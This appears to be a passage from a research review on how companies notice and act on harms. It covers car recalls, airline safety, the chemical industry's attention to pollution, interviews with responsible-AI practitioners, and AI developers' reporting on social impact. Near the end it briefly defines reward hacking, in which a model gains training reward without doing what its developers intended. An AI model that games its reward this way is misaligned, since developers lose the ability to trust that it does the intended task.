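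This is evidence against the idea that regulation automatically leads organisations to learn. A carmaker required to replace a faulty part in 200,000 cars can do so without asking why its engineers approved the part. That would be a kind of decoupling, in which the recall department complies but the design department works as it did before.

Regulation may still help carmakers learn, because they made their voluntary recalls knowing that a regulator might step in. Suppose the threat of forced recalls leads carmakers to recall 70 models themselves, and the regulator forces another 30 recalls. If each voluntary recall prevents two later defects and each forced one prevents one, regulation has prevented 170 defects, 140 of them through recalls counted as voluntary. Measuring the whole effect would require a comparison with carmakers that faced no regulator.

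Astvansh, Wang and Wei (2022) found in *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls* that news coverage influenced voluntary recalls but not forced ones, and only where the defect was severe. In a review, Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) note that outside threats can prompt or suppress voluntary recalls. A recall therefore counts as voluntary if the company acted before it was forced to, even if outside pressure influenced the decision.

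The two kinds of recall may also involve different defects and different companies. A carmaker is more likely to resist a recall when the defect is expensive or its cause is unclear, and such defects are harder to learn from. Well-run companies may both find their own defects early and have fewer of them later, even if neither kind of recall teaches them anything.

A recall count also differs from a defect count. Roddel's *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* describes University of Notre Dame research that found carmakers time their recalls to limit the damage to their share price, so one company's recall sets off a cluster of others. A company that got better at postponing recalls could seem for a while to have learned. *Learning from Conformance Quality Failures That Triggered Product Recalls*, a 2017 study of food recalls, describes the earlier evidence on learning from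 recalls as mixed.

Defects are close to a carmaker's mission because its engineers understand brakes and its buyers care whether the brakes work. Rhee argues that a carmaker's reputation for quality can increase or reduce the attention it gives to possible defects. The carmaker would not have this reason to pay attention to a harm that doesn't affect its reputation for quality.

A forced response to a peripheral harm could teach a company even less than a forced recall does, because the company may have nobody who can work out what went wrong. But companies are also less likely to act on such harms voluntarily. If a company would never study emotional dependence on its own, even shallow learning from a forced response would be an improvement. An order to employ specialists and keep studying the harm might work better than an order to fix one product, although the recall study didn't test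 that.

### Safety when money is short

Companies can put profit ahead of safety, as when a carmaker delays a recall to protect its share price. *Safe or Profitable?* (2019), by Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve, examines when airlines put safety first. It starts from performance feedback theory, which assumes that managers compare results with a target and look for remedies when the results fall short. An airline has targets for both safety and profit, but replacing aircraft that have a poor safety record is expensive.

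Gaba and Greve studied whether airlines changed their fleets after accidents. They predicted that when an airline misses both its safety and profit targets, managers start to worry about its survival and prioritise whichever goal seems to matter more for survival. According to *Less profitable airlines are more safety conscious than highly profitable ones*, a summary from INSEAD, the business school where both work, airlines with low profits changed their fleets more than those with high profits, and sold the models that seemed less safe.

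In an article in BusinessDay, they write that they had expected the opposite, since a financially secure airline can best afford new aircraft. They argue that a weak airline can't survive a reputation for crashing, while a very profitable one can lose some passengers and carry on, so an accident puts less pressure on its managers.

Managers therefore put safety ahead of profit when they think the company's survival depends on it. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* describes changing the fleet as a costly decision, which makes it better evidence of priorities than a promise to put passengers first. But changing the fleet doesn't stop staff from rushing checks or cutting other corners. An airline could sell the model that frightens passengers and recover the cost by spending less on maintenance, which passengers wouldn't notice. Unprofitable airlines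 also have other reasons to sell aircraft, so those that had an accident should be compared with equally unprofitable airlines that did not.

Studies of accidents themselves give less consistent results. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University examined all large American commercial airlines from 1990 to 2007. Dawn's *Less safety-conscious firms* (2015) reports his finding that accidents were most frequent when airlines were close to their profit targets, and less frequent when they were well above or below them. A manager just short of a target may be tempted to save on safety to reach it, while one far short gains little from small savings. By contrast, Corvinus University reports research in which more profitable airlines, and those with large maintenance budgets, had fewer accidents.

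These results conflict less than they seem to. Gaba and Greve studied what airlines do after an accident, while the other two studies counted accidents. A poor airline could have three accidents in ten years and change its fleet after each, while a rich one has a single accident and changes nothing. The poor airline would respond more strongly and still be more dangerous. Madsen and the Corvinus research disagree about airlines that are far below their targets, possibly because they covered different countries and years.

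Madsen told BYU News, in *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, that other industries would quite likely show the same pattern, and that airlines were a conservative test because they are very safe and heavily regulated. His point is about accidents, and it is less convincing for harms that customers don't see. Air safety is part of an airline's mission because its customers pay to arrive safely, and a crash kills customers and is widely reported within hours.

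Few peripheral harms threaten a company's survival in this way. A user who gives up his friends for a chatbot may be one of the company's most loyal customers. If concern for survival explains the airline result, the pattern should reverse here, and a chatbot company that is short of money should respond less to his case than a rich one would. That could change if lawsuits or a ban made the harm a threat to the company.

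### What the chemical industry noticed

Pollution is further from a company's mission than crashes or faulty brakes, and in the 1960s chemical companies had little reason of their own to look for it. In *Not All Events Are Attended Equally*, Hoffman and Ocasio (2001) asked why the American chemical industry noticed some environmental events and ignored others. They applied Ocasio's 1997 theory of attention to the whole industry.

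They chose eight events between 1962 and 1990 and paired those that looked alike, such as two oil spills of nearly the same size. They measured the industry's attention by counting articles in *Chemical Week*, a trade journal, and outsiders' attention by counting articles in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. The table gives the number of articles in the first year after each event.

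| Event | *Chemical Week* | *New York Times* |
|---|---|---|
| *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's book on pesticides, 1962 | 10 | 21 |
| Fire on the polluted Cuyahoga River in Cleveland, 1969 | 0 | 0 |
| First Earth Day, 1970 | 3 | 31 |
| *The Limits to Growth*, a book predicting global collapse, 1972 | 1 | 14 |
| Buried chemical waste at Love Canal, New York, 1978 | 10 | 35 |
| *Burmah Agate* oil spill, Texas, 1979 | 0 | 31 |
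| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Alaska, 1989 | 2 | 124 |
| Earth Day's twentieth anniversary, 1990 | 6 | 33 |

Outside attention alone did not guarantee coverage in the trade journal. The *Exxon Valdez* received by far the most coverage in the *New York Times*, and another 108 articles in the *Wall Street Journal*, but only two in the trade journal. Hoffman and Ocasio argue that the industry's attention depended on whom outsiders blamed. Newspapers held Exxon and the ship's captain responsible for the spill, and mentioned the chemical industry mainly because an Exxon subsidiary made chemicals for breaking up the oil. At Love Canal they blamed a chemical company, Hooker, and asked what other companies had buried. The river fire could have counted against the industry too, but the local paper treated it as an embarrassment for Cleveland and named no company.

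An industry may also pay attention to a work that doesn't blame it if its members worry about their image. *The Limits to Growth* criticised industrial society in general. *Chemical Week* reviewed it because it might have been another *Silent Spring*, and dropped the subject when it turned out not to be.

Only *Silent Spring* and Love Canal held the chemical industry's attention for long. Hoffman and Ocasio argue that in both cases outsiders contradicted what the industry believed about itself, and the two sides kept arguing about it. Chemical companies thought of themselves as scientific and progressive. They could dismiss the students who protested on Earth Day as ignorant of science, but Carson was harder to dismiss because she was a scientist and other prominent scientists made similar criticisms.

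Eight events are too few to test these explanations. Hoffman and Ocasio ran no regression and present their six hypotheses as ideas for others to test. Any pattern in the article counts is fragile. Across all eight events, the correlation between coverage in the two publications in the table is about −0.04, which is practically zero, but it rises to 0.46 without the *Exxon Valdez*. The evidence about image is also partly circular, because the only sign that the industry was worried about its image is what *Chemical Week* printed. The evidence about blame is better because it appeared in the newspapers before the trade journal covered the events.

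Paying attention to a finding also didn't mean adopting it. Much of what *Chemical Week* printed about *Silent Spring* defended the industry. One editorial described the industry's critics as "a motley lot ranging from superstitious illiterates and cultists to educated scientists", and Monsanto published a parody of the book. The industry had noticed the finding but was arguing against it. Love Canal led to a more practical response, though still only coverage rather than cleanup, when the journal started a monthly section on hazardous waste.

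The two events that held attention were also close to chemical companies' everyday business. *Silent Spring* attacked the products themselves, and Love Canal concerned waste that nearly every chemical company had to dispose of. This suggests that outsiders can get an industry to take a peripheral harm seriously if they connect it to the industry's main product and have the expertise to sustain the argument. Emotional dependence on chatbots would fit, because it concerns the product's ordinary use and psychologists can challenge a developer's account of it. Critics of low pay for data workers would find it harder, since a developer can blame the contractor that hired the workers, much as newspapers blamed Cleveland for the state of its river.

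## Interviews and surveys with people who work on AI harms inside companies

Articles in *Chemical Week* show which events the chemical industry noticed, but not what happened when an employee raised one of them at work. Researchers have asked employees at AI companies what happens when they raise concerns. Most of these studies cover responsible AI work, meaning company work on fairness, privacy, transparency and similar matters, usually done by staff outside the main product teams.

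Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 such studies, published between 2019 and August 2025. They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched the main computer science databases by keyword and other fields' databases more selectively, and followed citations until they found nothing new. Each paper had to be peer-reviewed and draw on people who work with AI in industry, so a paper that only tested a fairness tool on data didn't qualify.

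The review includes 106 interview studies, which average 27 participants each, as well as 28 surveys and 26 workshop studies. Only three papers used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people as they work, and only two used controlled experiments. Interviews, surveys and workshops can describe in detail how employees experience their work, but they can seldom show what caused a change. If a company hires a fairness specialist and its teams then run more tests, she may have persuaded them to, or the company may have hired her because it had already decided to test more.

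### More awareness, the same priority

Studies from about 2023 onwards describe a different workplace from the earlier ones. The table gives the main changes that Deng and colleagues report.

| | Earlier studies | Studies from about 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Many developers didn't think fairness or transparency concerned them | Developers without a responsible AI role can more often explain why it matters |
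| Jobs | Individual advocates improvised | Some companies employ specialist engineers, designers and policy analysts |
| Fairness testing | Often none, or only after a public incident | Some teams have regular procedures and check their training data early |
| Documentation | Patchy and voluntary | More standardised, and a performance target for some staff |
| Contact with users | Rare in practice | Some companies ask users to help find failures, usually late in development |

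Before these changes, developers might discover a bias "by happenstance" or discuss it at the water cooler. Some companies told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for problems. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes an example of the newer arrangement at an e-commerce platform, where one manager is responsible for the procedures staff use to try to make AI products fail and reports to the leadership on how well this testing works. A colleague rates the severity of each reported failure.

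The change in awareness is probably real. Vaast, whose study Deng and colleagues include, interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. The evidence for routine testing is weaker because most other comparisons are between different groups of people, and some of this evidence comes from practitioners who specialise in fairness. If a developer told researchers in 2019 that she had never run a fairness test and a specialist described his testing procedure in 2025, their accounts may differ because of their jobs rather than because practice changed.

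Greater awareness has not made work on AI harms a higher priority for companies. More than 120 of the 161 papers, from the earliest to the most recent, mention that companies give it less priority than other AI development. Responsible AI teams are short-staffed and often have to work within deadlines and budgets that product teams set. Several studies describe bias checks that were superficial because there was no time for thorough ones. Start-ups find this work even harder, since many are trying to survive.

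The multitask model predicts this combination when the bonus for other work is large enough. But Deng and colleagues also count more than 120 papers in which practitioners lacked the necessary expertise, as the theory of learning would predict. More time without training would not have helped much in one study, where many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what the measures meant, then picked some to argue that their model was fair.

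These counts of papers don't show what share of companies have either problem or how severe it is, and they give a paper with 12 interviewees the same weight as a survey of 1,000 people.

Practitioners also lack suitable tools for some harms. Standard fairness toolkits were made for systems that classify people or things, for example as good or bad credit risks. Developers of conversational systems told researchers that these toolkits were little help in assessing emotional manipulation or inappropriate tone. A team that wanted to measure emotional dependence would have to build much of its own method.

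### How a concern travels through a company

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people in 19 organisations in late 2019, most of them in the United States. Eleven volunteered for responsible AI work outside their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. When one interviewee raised algorithmic fairness, the usual response was "Whose job is this?"

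In several organisations, volunteers investigated possible bias in models due for release, and the company set up a full-time team only after seeing the results. The volunteers sometimes risked their careers, and many had trouble fitting the work into performance reviews that had no place for it. They also had to persuade the company that it had a problem. One interviewee took screenshots of troubling results and passed them around to influential colleagues.

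*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports on 25 interviews, mostly with people who worked or had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. The interviewees' colleagues were generally friendly. Product teams said they were happy to help, but then ran out of time before the launch. One interviewee, whom the study calls Sam, said nobody opposed her suggestions, but there was constant pressure to "get this thing out".

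Teams often asked for an ethics review after training a model and shortly before releasing it, when a serious objection was hard to act on. Reviewers who joined at the design stage had better experiences because the team could still change direction. Most reviewers had no authority to insist on joining early or on a change of direction. Morgan, a former engineer, said that sometimes no vice-president would support her team "getting in the way of somebody's product launch".

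Siva, a director who didn't work on ethics, had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said his company was well managed, so such issues "rarely surface". Academics had publicly criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. Six acquaintances are not a representative sample, but their answers suggest that many decisions never involve the people whom researchers usually interview.

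A concern can reach the right people and still fail because there is no quantitative evidence to support it. James, a doctoral student, interned at a company that made money from users' engagement. His task was to find evidence that the platform caused real-life harm, strong enough to show that the company would lose more money by carrying on than by slowing down. He didn't see any such evidence while he was there, and the company's data systems were poorly suited to producing it. Without that evidence, the company kept increasing engagement.

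Engineers who agreed to test for fairness asked what score they had to reach, perhaps 80% or 85%, and often there was no clear answer. More testing can't settle this, because how much worse a product can acceptably work for one group than for another is partly a moral and legal question.

Companies also lose work that they have already done. James had three bosses in three months, and couldn't find out which projects others had tried before him. Reorganisations like these break up the relationships through which employees learn much of this subject. For *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job*, Madaio, Kapania and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 practitioners and 24 people who teach responsible AI across 16 organisations. Practitioners learned partly by searching for information and partly from colleagues. The teaching material leaned towards calculations and procedures. Some interviewees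 wanted to learn more about how AI harms people in society, which could conflict with their organisations' priorities. *The Conduit by which Change Happens* (Solyst, Wilcox and Madaio, 2025), based on workshops with 21 such teachers, also describes learning from colleagues as a continuing part of the work. A company that moves these people around may therefore lose knowledge that nobody has written down.

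Raising a concern can be risky. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his previous company, left because he expected to discover a serious problem just before or after a launch. He thought he would then have to become a whistleblower, and saw no protection for one. Ayesha, a woman of colour who had worked at several technology companies, said that the people most committed to the work often came from marginalised groups. Interviewees cited the widely reported departure of Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist, from Google as evidence of what such people risk. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed had left their organisations by October 2020, but the researchers don't report why, and people in technology change jobs often.

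### What a formal process changes

Ali and colleagues describe this as decoupling, but they don't think the ethics jobs are merely for show. Their interviewees did change products when they found a sympathetic manager or an engineer who cared, so the results depended on who was in the team. Ali and colleagues also describe another kind of decoupling, in which staff follow the policy but it does little to produce the intended result, for example when a company reviews every product for fairness two weeks before launch, when it can change almost nothing.

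A few interviewees worked at companies that required an assessment at the start of development. If the assessment identified a sensitive use, a committee had to approve the product. These interviewees mostly liked the system, and others pointed to privacy and security checks as a model. This kind of assessment establishes in advance who has to review a concern, so the review no longer depends on a volunteer.

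Compulsory reviews can't make people look carefully for harms. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) studied practitioners who were not enthusiastic about responsible AI. Those at companies with compulsory reviews often found them bureaucratic. Participants in the study's comparison group tended to list obvious harms and routine fixes, and one asked, "Okay, is this the end of it?" Other participants read stories about how AI products had harmed people, and some began to connect the stories with gaps in their own work. The groups were too small for statistical conclusions, and thinking of more harms during a study is easier than delaying a product afterwards.

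In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked at how practitioners adapted a fairness checklist to their own work. Adapting it may help them find a common language, but it also caused tension over who was responsible for the process. A company can therefore give every team a checklist without settling that question, which the volunteers also faced in 2019.

### Four arguments for support

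*Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024) argues for studying what has led companies to prioritise responsible AI in the past, because regulation can be slow and imprecise. Deng and colleagues identify four arguments that practitioners use, or could use, to win support from their teams and leaders.

**Advocates try to make the work easier** by offering tools that fit into the way a team already builds and tests its models, and that explain which measure to use and what to do about a bad result. Similarly, cities adopted better wording mainly where they already sent a letter. But cutting a fairness test from two weeks to two days doesn't give a manager any reason to delay a launch if the product fails the test.

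**Responsible products pay off in the long run.** They keep customers' trust, protect the brand and reduce legal risk, and fixing a fault costs less before release than after. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed raised the issue of reputation in meetings by asking, "What if ProPublica found out about ...?", referring to the American investigative news organisation. Kate, whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams. She told them she had come to help them make a better product.

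**Customers want it.** In some companies, work on explaining a model's decisions gained support after customers asked for it. A company that meets such a request can expect a sale soon, whereas the benefit to its reputation may take years to appear. This argument works only when customers themselves object to the harm. Someone who buys a model seldom sees the people who labelled its training data, and a lonely user may be asking for more of what harms him.

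Some practitioners argue that work on AI harms is a condition of doing business because the law requires it, or soon will. This argument is most persuasive in companies that already have strong legal and compliance departments. The priority given to privacy suggests that it can be effective. Four surveys compared how practitioners ranked different concerns, and privacy came first in all four, while the rankings of fairness and transparency varied. Deng and colleagues connect privacy's ranking with laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Privacy may also be easier for engineers to understand than fairness, so the law may not explain the whole difference.

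Companies sometimes prepare for a law by writing policies and hiring staff before it takes effect. They may also learn to satisfy it with little effort. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to anti-discrimination law and found that where the law was vague, firms created procedures that courts accepted as evidence of care, even if the firms treated their employees as before. Deng and colleagues suggest that something similar may already be starting in responsible AI.

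### The trouble with the profit argument

Researchers and practitioners disagree most about the second argument. Its defenders say that a company can't fully separate its commercial interests from society's. Zimmer and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the long-term financial value of responsible AI should be central to a company's strategy. Many practitioners use the argument because it gets them staff and money, without which the work goes back to volunteers.

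Deng and colleagues review studies describing organisations that adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations, and others that followed ethical practices only where these suited the business. Practitioners said that appealing to profit was more likely to produce superficial compliance than real change.

Suppose, for example, that a harm would cost $2 million to fix, and that a scandal about it would cost the company $30 million. If managers think there is a 10% chance that the public will find out, they expect to lose $3 million by doing nothing, so the fix pays for itself. But if they can reduce the chance to 2% by letting fewer people see the finding, the expected loss falls to $600,000 and the fix no longer pays, even though the harm to users is the same. An advocate who relies on the fear of exposure therefore also gives the company a reason to hide the harm.

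Kate's argument about better products avoids this problem, but it works only for harms that also make the product worse, such as flattery. James looked at harms caused by engagement itself, so a remedy would have lowered the metric the company used to judge its success. Emotional dependence may be another such harm. If so, Kate's argument from profit would be weakest where the product does the most damage.

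Critics of the profit argument don't have a full replacement for it. Two of the studies in the review propose ways for employees to raise concerns outside the company when internal channels fail, but it is unclear whether charities, journalists or other organisations would support them. It seems reasonable to use the profit argument to get a team started, as long as the company also agrees on what the team may do when a fix costs money. One could test the critics' claim by following projects that companies approved for their financial benefits and checking which survive when the benefits don't appear.

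### Whom the interviews miss

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people for 25 interviews. Many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Those who refused may have had worse experiences than those who took part, or they may have had no complaints and not wanted to spend an hour being interviewed. Rakova and colleagues recruited some participants through earlier ones, who are likely to know people with similar views.

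People's accounts of their work also depend on what they are asked. Ali and colleagues told participants that they were interested in barriers and challenges, which made participants likely to mention barriers. Someone whose company rejected her project may also blame its priorities when the problem was her weak evidence. The researchers usually couldn't check, because they had no access to the finding, the meeting minutes or the manager who rejected it.

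Few of those managers appear in the studies. Most participants are engineers, responsible AI specialists or user researchers, and Deng and colleagues want future work to include more product managers, lawyers and executives. However, one survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe found that their companies struggled to turn general guidelines into steps in product development. The specialists mostly complain about priorities rather than practical problems like this one. Interviewing both the people who made a rejected proposal and those who rejected it would be more useful than doing more interviews with only one side.

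People who work on AI harms inside companies would like more veto power. Rakova and colleagues held a workshop in which 13 groups discussed an imaginary AI company, and several recommended a veto that no other consideration could override. The participants had chosen to attend an event on responsible AI, so their support for this was to be expected.

The studies are also mostly about Western countries. Deng and colleagues give conflicting figures for the share of studies that included Americans (about 80% and 38%), but count only nine papers with participants from Asia. One study comparing the United States and China found that American technology workers worried that big data would worsen racial and gender inequality, while Chinese workers were more hopeful that it would narrow income gaps between regions. Workers in one country may therefore not think of a harm that workers in the other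 consider peripheral.

Five of the nine people who wrote the review work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies that met its criteria. They know the subject well, but they were partly summarising their own work, and Microsoft produced one of the toolkits whose growing use they describe.

The largest gap in the research is on the companies that build the most capable models. Most of the 161 studies are about older kinds of machine learning, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Few interview studies from 2025 or 2026 do this. Reuel and colleagues' ten interviews included people from commercial developers but covered what developers evaluate and report. These companies are younger than most of the firms in the review and under more public scrutiny, and their staff may have more influence because they are hard to replace.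 These differences could make a concern move through these companies faster or slower than it did at Siva's company.

Written commitments are a poor substitute for interviews. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic 90% for its commitments on speaking up, which included anonymous reporting to the officer in charge of its safety policy and protection from retaliation. These reports were for breaches of that policy, so an employee worried about a harm it didn't mention would have had no breach to report.

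## What AI developers' own documents measure and leave out

Developers often release a new model with a report of test results, called a model card or system card. Unlike a safety policy, which states what a company intends to do, these reports show at least some of what it has measured. Reuel and colleagues scored 186 of these reports, published between 2018 and September 2025. They also collected 248 sources that appeared after a model's release, such as papers and leaderboards. Of these, 211 came entirely from people outside the company that built the model.

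Sixteen volunteers scored each report from 0 to 3 on how much detail it gave about each of seven kinds of social impact. For privacy, a report got 0 if it didn't mention the subject, 1 for a vague statement that the developer checks for leaks of personal data, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for a result with enough detail for a reader to understand the test. When two volunteers scored the same item separately, they gave it the same score 85% of the time.

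First-party evaluations, in which developers tested their own models, averaged 0.77, while third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. The gap appeared in every category except data workers, which had no third-party evaluations.

The study's counting method explains part of this gap. A developer's report gets a zero for every subject it leaves out, but an outside paper on bias doesn't seem to get a zero for ignoring privacy. The published figures allow a rough correction. The release reports alone average about 0.56 with the zeros (the 0.77 probably includes tests that developers published later) and about 1.7 without them, which closes about half of the gap. The study also included only peer-reviewed outside papers, and reviewers usually insist on a description of the method. Even so, developers who report a test seem to describe it in less detail than outsiders would.

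The table shows how many release reports mentioned each subject and how many outside results the researchers found. An outside result is one model's result in one category, so a single paper can supply several.

| Subject | Release reports that mention it (of 186) | Outside results |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 93 (50%) | 1,388 |
| Financial costs | 86 (46%) | 164 |
| Environmental costs | 77 (41%) | 154 |
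| Unequal performance for different groups | 65 (35%) | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 61 (33%) | 465 |
| Privacy | 32 (17%) | 162 |
| Data workers and content moderators | 15 (8%) | 0 |

About half of the outside results concern sensitive content, which is also the subject developers mention most. An interviewee at a start-up said that people know more about sensitive content than about the other categories and find it easier to measure. A university researcher said that companies focus on toxic language because they already manage it as a corporate risk. Both explanations are plausible, since anyone can post a screenshot of a chatbot using a slur, which can quickly embarrass the company that made it.

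The search covered evaluations of particular models and would have missed a newspaper investigation of a labelling contractor, so the zero for data workers doesn't mean that nobody outside has studied them. But while outsiders can test a model for bias by asking it questions, they can't learn that way what the people who labelled its training data earned. The developer and its contractors hold almost all the evidence about this harm.

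### How far reporting has declined

Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers report less than they used to, especially on the environment and bias, but their quarterly figures don't show a steady decline. The average over all seven categories fell to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025, the lowest for any quarter with more than one model, then rose to 0.66 in the third. The second-quarter average covers 22 models and the third-quarter average only 11, so a few careful reports could account for much of the rise.

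Combining the quarters into years, and giving each model equal weight, makes the pattern easier to see.

| Year | Models | All seven categories | Bias | Sensitive content | Environment | Data workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 | 0.35 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

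The claim about the environment is well supported, although the largest fall came between 2022 and 2023 and the score rose slightly in 2024. The claim about bias is weaker. Reporting on bias fell in 2024 and then stayed level, and its score of 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025 was the highest since early 2023. The environment score did not recover that quarter, falling from 0.27 to 0.18, and the score for data workers stayed at zero.

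An average can also fall without any developer changing how much it reports. Universities and non-profit groups tend to report more on environmental impact than companies do, so the average drops if they release a smaller share of the models each year. Comparing successive models from one developer avoids this problem, so it gives better evidence than the yearly averages that some developers have cut back on reporting. Meta gave detailed results on bias for its OPT model and the first two generations of Llama, but mentioned bias only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Google and Anthropic show similar declines.

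Developers publish some results only after releasing a model. OpenAI published a fairness evaluation of GPT-3.5 about a year and a half after the model's release, and environmental figures for Mistral Large and Google's Gemini 2.0 came out six to eighteen months after those models did. By then many customers had chosen a model.

### A missing report and a missing test

A company that ran a test but didn't publish it can still score zero, so the 8% figure for data workers shows only how many reports discuss them, not how many companies have looked into their conditions.

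The interviews suggest that companies both skip tests and withhold results. One company employee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us", which implies that many results are missing because nobody ran the tests. The same employee spoke of downplaying bias, and another interviewee said that companies avoid reporting on the environment.

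Some developers would have trouble reporting even if they wanted to. An interviewee at a non-profit said that it lacked the staff for social impact evaluations. Another, at a company, said that some cloud providers won't even reveal the postcode of the data centre being used, which makes it hard to turn energy use into carbon emissions. If training a model takes a million kilowatt-hours, it causes 50 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions where local power stations emit 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, and 700 tonnes where they emit 700 grams. Developers that don't know the location can still publish their energy use, but most don't.

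These accounts come from only ten people, five at companies and the others at non-profits, universities and a civil society organisation. The researchers found them through their own contacts and then through the interviewees' contacts. The interview guide also included an instruction to show interviewees graphs of the trends before asking why the trends were occurring. People who have just seen a falling line will usually offer a reason for it, even if the fall isn't real. The interviews are more useful for explaining why companies withhold or skip tests than for confirming that they do so more often now.

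The study measured how much detail a developer gave, so a clear description of a poor test could earn a high score of 3. A published result shows that a harm has reached measurement, the third of the five stages of uptake. It doesn't show that a bad result could have delayed the release.

### A harder test of transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100, with one point for each listed item they disclose about their main model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 2023 average of 37. The third edition was still the latest in October 2026, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

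This is weaker evidence of decline than it looks, because the researchers had changed the test. Of the 100 items in the 2025 edition, 55 were new, 36 were reworked and 9 stayed the same. The researchers deliberately made several items stricter. In earlier editions a company could earn a point by describing its model's abilities in broad terms such as "text generation", while in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

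The number of companies submitting reports also fell, from fourteen in 2024 to seven in 2025. The researchers had to gather public information themselves for another six, including Anthropic and xAI. Companies can disclose new facts in their own reports, and such disclosures had produced much of the improvement in 2024. The 18-point fall therefore combines the effects of harder questions, less cooperation and any real loss of openness.

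Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* notes that the scoring criteria changed, then reports that scores fell, with Meta dropping from 60 to 31. Amazon lost only 2 points and Anthropic 5 under the same new criteria, so the change can't easily explain all of Meta's drop. The clearest evidence of declining transparency is that AI21 Labs published the energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, although its total score was still among the three highest.

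The index covers some peripheral harms directly. One point is for how a company pays and protects the workers who create its data and where those workers live, and three are for the energy, carbon and water used in training. These four are among 34 points for what goes into a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34, so none can have earned all four.

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned on average around five times as many points on this group of items as the other developers, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Business customers may ask for such information before they sign a contract, which would fit what practitioners say about customers getting work on AI harms approved. But there were only four such companies, and all four had written their own reports. Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts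 into dealing with the researchers. After companies saw their first scores and sent in corrections and clarifications, the average rose by almost 10 points.

Some of the companies that refused to take part gave reasons. One said its team was too busy to prepare a report. Another appealed directly to its organisational identity, saying it didn't view itself as an AI developer.

The index gives a company a point for publishing the list of risks it considered, whatever is on the list, so the point doesn't show whether the company considered peripheral harms. A developer that lists only weapons and hacking can score as well on that item as one that also lists loneliness.

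### What company researchers write about

Release reports leave out much of developers' research. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) instead collected 9,439 research papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They classed 1,178 as research on safety and reliability, with the help of a language model, and then searched the papers' titles and abstracts for words connected with risks that arise once people use a model.

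The table gives the number of papers on each subject, adjusted for authorship. A paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

| Subject | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 |
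| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |
| All generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 |

Together these subjects account for 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. Both figures are low partly because they are shares of everything published on generative AI, including papers on faster training and better translation, rather than shares of safety research. The difference between them is modest, given that universities have no product to protect.

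Companies wrote fewer than half as many papers as universities overall, but almost as many about hallucinations and other errors. Product teams already want to fix these errors because a model that invents facts is a worse product. Companies gave misinformation and medical uses far less attention than universities did. On persuasion, flattery and addiction, the ratio of university to company papers is close to the ratio for all papers, which suggests that both groups neglected the subject about equally.

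Even six company papers on that subject may be an overcount, because the search words included "reward hacking", in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. That can happen without the model persuading a user of anything. The search could also have missed relevant papers, such as those about loneliness or emotional reliance that used none of the search words. It therefore can't fully support the claim by Strauss and colleagues that no paper in their sample covered addiction or forming relationships with AI, though such papers were probably rare.

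OpenAI and Anthropic were both testing for bias, even if they published few papers about it, so the claim that only academics now study ethics and bias in generative AI goes too far. Reuel and colleagues gave OpenAI's release reports an average score of 1.47 out of 3 for bias, and Anthropic's 1.22. The study that made the claim excluded system cards, where developers report much of their testing, and its graph leaves out any category in which an institution had fewer than ten papers.

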